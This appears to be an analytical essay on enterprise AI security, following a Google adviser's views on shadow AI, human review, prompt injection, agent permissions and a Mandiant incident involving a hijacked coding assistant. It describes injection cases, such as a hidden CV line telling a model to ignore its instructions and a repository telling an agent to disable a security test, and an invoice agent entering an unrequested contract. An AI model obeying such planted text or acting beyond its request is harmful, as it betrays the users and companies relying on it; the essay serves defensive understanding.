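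The ranking helps a company decide which tools to allow. The provider of a consumer-grade tool may learn from what users type, while the provider of an enterprise-grade tool either doesn't by default or lets the customer refuse. Chuvakin told Witts that using a consumer tool to write marketing copy from public data is "not good, but nobody's going to die". An engineer writing a driver for the company's own hardware should use only an enterprise tool, because the code is probably a trade secret. For the most sensitive work, he suggests running an open model in the company's own data centre, or not using AI at all.

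AI tools with an enterprise licence can still be shadow AI, meaning AI that employees use without their organisation's approval. *Shadow AI Strikes Back* (Kaganovich, 2025) describes teams that buy business-grade AI tools without approval, sometimes with their managers' encouragement, because the official process is too slow. Several teams may end up paying for tools that do the same thing.

An acceptable use policy turns these decisions into rules employees can follow. Kaganovich recommends that the policy give examples of what not to put in a prompt, such as customer data, network configurations or penetration test results, and explain why. She also recommends a quick procedure for exceptions. Questions about ethical use should go to someone other than the CISO. Chuvakin told Witts that this division of work has improved since 2024. The legal department now handles most ethics questions,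 he said, while the CISO keeps security, compliance and perhaps privacy.

### Why he opposes bans

Many CISOs would rather block AI tools, but Chuvakin has argued against this for years. He thinks a ban leads employees to use the tools without the company's knowledge. In one talk he showed how easily this happens by pointing his phone's camera at a screen and asking Google's Gemini to improve the presentation, which no company firewall can prevent. He also told Witts that in companies that don't officially use AI, the percentage of employees using it can be in the 70s, though he didn't name the studies.

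In *Blocking shadow agents won’t work. Here’s a more secure way forward*, Chuvakin and Kaganovich (September 2025) extended the argument to AI agents that employees bring to work. They wrote that blocking had often increased the risk of shadow AI, but gave no figures. Their three examples are hypothetical. In one, a sales director gives an email agent access to all his accounts. The agent mistakes a client's confidential restructuring plan for a message from a new customer and sends out a welcome email containing details of the plan. They concluded that an approved enterprise agent could have helped in all three cases. Their employer sells enterprise agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

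They said then that the threat of shadow agents had "yet to materialize". Six months later, Chuvakin gave a talk on governing shadow agents at the RSA security conference. According to Security Boulevard's *My Really Fun RSA 2026 Presentations!* (2026), he had written most of it before the agent OpenClaw "became a thing", then updated it. The announcement now described shadow agents as the new threat and said that employees were already using them. His advice had barely changed. He still recommended finding the agents, assessing them, and bringing the useful ones into an official programme.

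Two of his Google colleagues, Mayer and Meyer (2025), take a firmer line in *Shadow AI*. They agree that bans alone are short-sighted, and they too mention private phones. But for regulated companies they recommend preventive controls and, where necessary, proportionate disciplinary action alongside approved tools. This seems more realistic for a hospital or a bank. Offering an approved tool helps employees who have no alternative, but it may not stop someone who already has a good one from pasting patient records into a consumer tool.

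### His change of mind about human review

For years Chuvakin also told companies to keep a "human in the loop", someone who checks an AI system's work before it takes effect. Kaganovich and Chuvakin wanted technical triggers requiring a person to review, approve or reject certain decisions, and Chuvakin's Cybersecurity Dive post recommends the same for critical ones. As late as October 2025, Chuvakin and Kaganovich (2025) called such controls "paramount" in *10 Tips for Governing AI Agents* and wanted explicit human confirmation before an agent deleted large amounts of data, authorised a significant payment or changed security settings.

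By March 2026 he had grown wary of human review. He told Witts that it had become "a mantra" for him until he built an app connected to his podcast. The app's results were right 85% of the time and very wrong the other 15%, so he had to check them all, and he tired of it within about a day. He also quoted a colleague who found that reviewing a task took almost as much mental effort as doing it, with the added stress of having to understand it quickly and make a high-stakes decision.

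One man's boredom with a podcast app is weak evidence about how a bank should approve payments. But his app made frequent mistakes for him to find. A reviewer whose system is right 99% of the time would probably find it even harder to stay attentive, and the rare mistake could be just as costly.

His advice has changed less than the story suggests. In October he had already limited mandatory confirmation to critical or irreversible actions. He still wants human review for critical tasks where a mistake would be disastrous, but he now adds that the task must be rare and an expert must be available. A company that expects one employee to approve hundreds of large payments a day would not meet those conditions.

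He told Witts that Google's own security teams found another way to avoid the problem. They listed the decisions they had planned to leave to people, worked out how a person would make each one, and automated them instead. That works when people can explain how they decide. Neither his old advice nor his new advice helps a CISO much with decisions that are critical, frequent and hard to put into rules.

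## 2025 to 2026: prompt injection, agents and the limits of existing controls

In their other two rules from January 2026, Curry and Chuvakin tell companies to treat prompts like code and to make AI agents act under their users' identities. Both rules largely address prompt injection, which by 2026 had become the hardest test of the claim that existing controls carry over to AI.

### How prompt injection works

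Suppose a recruiter's program asks a language model to score whether a CV meets the company's requirements. The program sends the instruction and the CV to the model as one block of text. If a candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, the model may obey. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025.

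Existing controls handle this badly because the candidate never breaks into anything. The program is allowed to read CVs and approve interviews, so access control permits both. Encryption and network limits don't help either, since the CV arrived through the normal application channel. The logs show nothing unusual, only a CV followed by an approval.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Curry and Chuvakin call prompt injection "the new SQL injection" in how easy it is for attackers to use. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose a shop's website lets staff look up orders by surname, and the program pastes whatever they type into a command:

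`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

An attacker who reaches the form types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name. The first quotation mark ends the surname early, and the rest becomes part of the command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

One always equals one, so the database returns every order in the shop.

The reliable fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The command's meaning is already fixed, so the database searches for a customer literally named `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. The developer doesn't have to recognise an attack, because nothing a visitor types can become an instruction.

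David C argues that language models don't separate instructions from data. A model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Developers can mark part of the text as data and train the model to give their own instructions priority. These measures make attacks harder, but the underlying technology still doesn't make the distinction. He thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Google's own engineers had already conceded in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) that current models don't rigorously separate instructions from untrusted material in a prompt.

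David C calls the comparison with SQL injection "dangerous", but this doesn't contradict the two Google advisers, because he is comparing the fixes and they are comparing how easy the attacks are. The advisers are probably right about the ease, since anyone who can write a sentence can attempt a prompt injection. He worries that people with experience in web security will hear the comparison and expect the same fixes to work. The January post does little to prevent this, because it recommends a product that inspects every prompt, although he warns that no product can fully remove the risk. His criticism applies even more to Google's 2023 guide to SAIF, which suggested adapting defences against SQL injection to prompt injection.

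He prefers to compare prompt injection with the "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so developers should limit what the model can do after an attack succeeds. He likes a rule from an online exchange between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A model reading email from strangers would get only the tools the company would give a stranger. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

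"Treat prompts like code" fits this argument better than the SQL comparison does. If a model may act on any text it reads, every incoming email is potentially a program by an unknown author. Companies already know to refuse such programs or run them where they can't do damage. An email assistant can't refuse its email, so the remaining option is to limit the damage an email can do.

### His changing view of filters

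In *RSA 2025*, his May 2025 review of the RSA security conference, Chuvakin (2025) asked whether the industry was going back to a "WAF-but-for-AI" and said he hoped not. A web application firewall (WAF) blocks requests that look like attacks before they reach a website. He called doing this for AI "the wrong approach" and cited a saying that filtering out known bad input never truly works. Eight months later, he and Curry recommended "a dedicated AI firewall" and suggested Model Armor, which their employer sells.

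Curry and Beanish describe Model Armor as an "LLM firewall". It checks prompts for injection attempts, malicious links and malware, and the model's answers for personal or financial data. They also suggest having a second, faster model judge each prompt before the main model receives it.

Chuvakin came closest to reconciling the two positions in June 2025, between the two statements, when he wrote that model-based filters, combined with training against attacks, can reduce the risk of prompt injection "but not completely eliminate it". On this view, a filter is useful as one layer of defence, but it is a mistake to rely on it alone. A trained model may also catch a reworded attack that a list of forbidden phrases would miss. David C warns specifically against such lists, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

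That makes the change smaller than it looks, but the January post recommends the firewall without repeating the June warning. The warning matters because *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, from Lenny's Newsletter, reports that Sander Schulhoff, who ran the first prompt injection competition, found that the guardrails companies buy don't work. Checking answers for leaked data seems more promising because a payment card number has a recognisable format, but an attacker could ask the model to spell the number out in words.

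### From chatbots to agents

By January 2026 Chuvakin's question had shifted to why agent security is so different from "just" the security of language models, as worded in the notes for a Cloud Security Podcast episode that month. In March he gave Witts his short answer, which was that "agents act". A start-up at the RSA conference had said almost the same thing, that chatbots talk but agents do. A company therefore has to govern which tools an agent may use and when, as well as where its data goes.

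Agents also give attackers more opportunities. Díaz and colleagues explain that an agent often works in a loop, in which it makes a plan, uses a tool, reads the result and revises the plan. Each result may contain hostile text. Many agents also have a memory, so one that summarises a malicious document may store the attacker's instruction as a fact and act on it weeks later in an unrelated task.

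They use the term "rogue actions" for harmful things an agent does, whether or not an attacker caused them. For example, an agent asked to "email Mike about the project update" may write to the wrong Mike. Chuvakin's June 2025 post likewise lists alignment, meaning whether an agent's actions match what its user intended, among the reasons agents are hard to secure. In 2023 he had mostly set aside harm that needs no attacker, but modest forms of it, such as misdirected emails and accidental purchases, are now part of the discussion.

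He also told Witts why he thought securing agents had become such a large theme at the 2026 conference. He suspected that people had concluded they could handle chatbots "using traditional technologies" but not agents, and that they now had to bring in identity, data security and governance. The contrast he attributed to them is odd, because all three are old disciplines. His colleague Nick Godfrey made a similar contrast that month, writing that "You can’t bring traditional security to an AI fight" and later calling identity "once again the new perimeter".

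Chuvakin's own June 2025 post has the same tension. He wrote that agents demand "a new security paradigm", but also that security leaders are often surprised by how much a "1980s-style" control helps. That control is least privilege, which gives each account only the permissions it needs. Díaz and colleagues want to apply it to agents in a new way, changing an agent's permissions with each task so that an agent helping with creative writing can't delete files. An employee's permissions, by contrast, usually stay the same all day.

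### Identity propagation

Suppose a company's internal agent can look up pay records, and an intern asks it what the head of sales earns. If the agent uses its own account, which has access to every record, the payroll system will allow the request and return the salary. Only the model's judgement then keeps the salary from the intern, who may be able to persuade the model to reveal it.

Identity propagation passes the intern's own identity and permissions to every system the agent uses on her behalf. As Curry and Beanish describe it, she logs in to the application, which sends the agent a token that identifies her. The agent checks the token and passes it to the payroll system, which applies her permissions and denies her request, however cleverly she worded it. They consider the agent's own account suitable only where all the agent's users have the same permissions.

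The method gives less protection to users with more permissions. If the payroll manager's agent reads a malicious email, it carries out the hidden instruction with the manager's permissions. Under Willison and Bista's rule, the agent would lose access to payroll while reading outside email. That is safer, but the manager could no longer ask it to answer an employee's emailed question about pay.

A user's permission to do something also does not mean that she asked the agent to do it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for CISOs, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent detects that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The company allows payments to that supplier and the amount is within the limit, but nobody asked the agent to enter a new contract. An employee would probably ask a manager,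 and ordinary software would stop because no rule covered the case.

OpenAI therefore recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the current task, with separate approval for a new commitment. It also wants each agent to have an identity distinct from its user's, so investigators can tell whether the agent or the user acted. This goes further than the January post, which focuses on passing the user's identity to each tool.

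### Two layers of defence

Chuvakin takes his wider approach to agents from Díaz and colleagues, who combine existing controls with model hardening. Before an agent acts, a "policy engine" outside the model checks the action against fixed rules. It might block purchases above $500 and ask the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. In Chuvakin's example, a user asks an agent to set up a virtual machine, but an injected instruction makes the agent try to delete every database. The engine blocks the deletion even though the attacker has fooled the model.

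Such rules are predictable but don't account for context. Sending an email after reading a document may be what the user wanted, or it may be theft. Model hardening addresses this by training the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. A separate model can also check the agent's plan for signs of danger. These defences handle unfamiliar situations better, but a new attack may still get past them.

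"Both are a must," Chuvakin told Witts, adding that blocking network access is much easier than teaching a model not to use it. He also mentioned an agent that could read a company's customer records but not change them. He liked the restriction but noted that such an agent could still copy the records onto a public website.

The two layers aren't equally dependable. Díaz and colleagues say that model-based defences alone are inadequate for critical or irreversible actions. Most companies also rent their models, so the supplier does the hardening and the company manages only permissions and network limits. In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier said there were "zero agentic AI systems" secure against these attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025). A CISO who believes him should plan for the model to fail.

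Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a demonstration customer support agent that Google built on the assumption that someone could manipulate it. Google put the checks on the agent's actions outside the model. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reported in November that Google's Amanda Walker treats agents as an insider-risk problem "operating at machine speed". Managing insider risk, the danger from people who already have legitimate access, is another old security discipline.

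### The Mandiant case

Real attacks now offer a better test than the laboratory experiments of 2022. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report from Google's incident response business, describes a break-in at an online software company. An attacker took over a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, which then recommended a PyPI package that the attacker had poisoned. PyPI is a public library of Python software. The table shows how the attack progressed from there until it spread through GitHub, where the company kept its code.

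| Step | Old or new? | Control that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker hijacks the developer's AI session | Old method, new target | Unclear: Mandiant doesn't explain how the attacker got in |
| Assistant recommends the poisoned package | New | A check against a list of approved packages |
| Package installs data-stealing malware | Old | The same check, with downloads only from an internal library |
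| Attacker steals GitHub access tokens | Old | Short-lived tokens, stored out of the assistant's reach |
| Worm spreads through about 100 code repositories | Old | Tokens limited to a few repositories; review of changes |
| Worm sends out secrets and source code | Old | Limits on outgoing network connections |
| Second employee installs a poisoned company package | Old | A signed provenance record from the official build system |

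Mandiant recommends the package checks, credential protection and network limits. Companies already use narrower tokens, code review and provenance checks as well. The provenance check would fail if the attacker had also gained control of the build system.

Only one step is clearly new, and an old control, a list of approved packages, could have stopped the attack there. Such a list works the same way whether the bad suggestion comes from an AI assistant, a colleague or a website. The newer measures in the January post would probably have helped less. A firewall that screens for malicious intent might not flag a plausible package name. Identity propagation wouldn't have helped much either, because the attacker was already using the developer's own session and tokens.

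This is good evidence for Chuvakin's view that most security work carries over, particularly as Mandiant chose the case to illustrate novel uses of AI. But it is only one case, and coding assistants suit old controls unusually well, because a company can limit its developers to approved packages in a way it can't limit the emails its customers send. Attackers are also already exploiting the newer weakness, prompt injection. Mandiant reports that a group it calls UNC6780 used it to manipulate coding assistants and AI security scanners.

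Logs would have helped the company trace the worm. Chris Betz, the current CISO of Google Cloud, is mainly concerned with being able to audit and reverse every agent action as well as trace it, according to *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security* (Zorz, 2026). A company can restore a damaged repository, but it can't undo the theft of its source code.

### Getting the fundamentals right

OpenAI's guide contains an invented case much like Mandiant's. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. OpenAI calls instructions to the model "a weak defense" and relies instead on rules that block unapproved packages and let the agent propose a change but not deploy it. It says the underlying concepts "should be familiar to security leaders", although companies are extending them for agents.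 OpenAI sells agents, so it too benefits if customers find them manageable. Willison (2026), who has been writing about prompt injection for years, also recommends old methods for coding agents: isolating them, restricting their network access, monitoring them and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach.

Chuvakin gave similar advice in his April review of the 2026 conference, which Security Boulevard published as *RSA 2026* (2026). His main lesson was "Get the fundamentals right". He was pleased that vendors had begun to protect agents, their identities and their training data, after complaining a year earlier that few people discussed securing AI. He mocked companies that think restricting a chatbot through its written instructions counts as AI security. In May, in *EP275 Google Cloud Next 2026*, Chuvakin (2026) said that AI security "is not an island".

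The advice about fundamentals was mainly about attackers who use AI, and he supported it with an old adage that an application without obvious holes gives them nothing to find. That works for a badly configured server, which a company can repair, but not for an assistant that reads email from strangers if David C is right that nobody knows how to stop it from following instructions in what it reads. Good permissions can keep an attacker from reaching the payroll system through the assistant, but they can't stop the assistant from misusing the access it needs to do its job.
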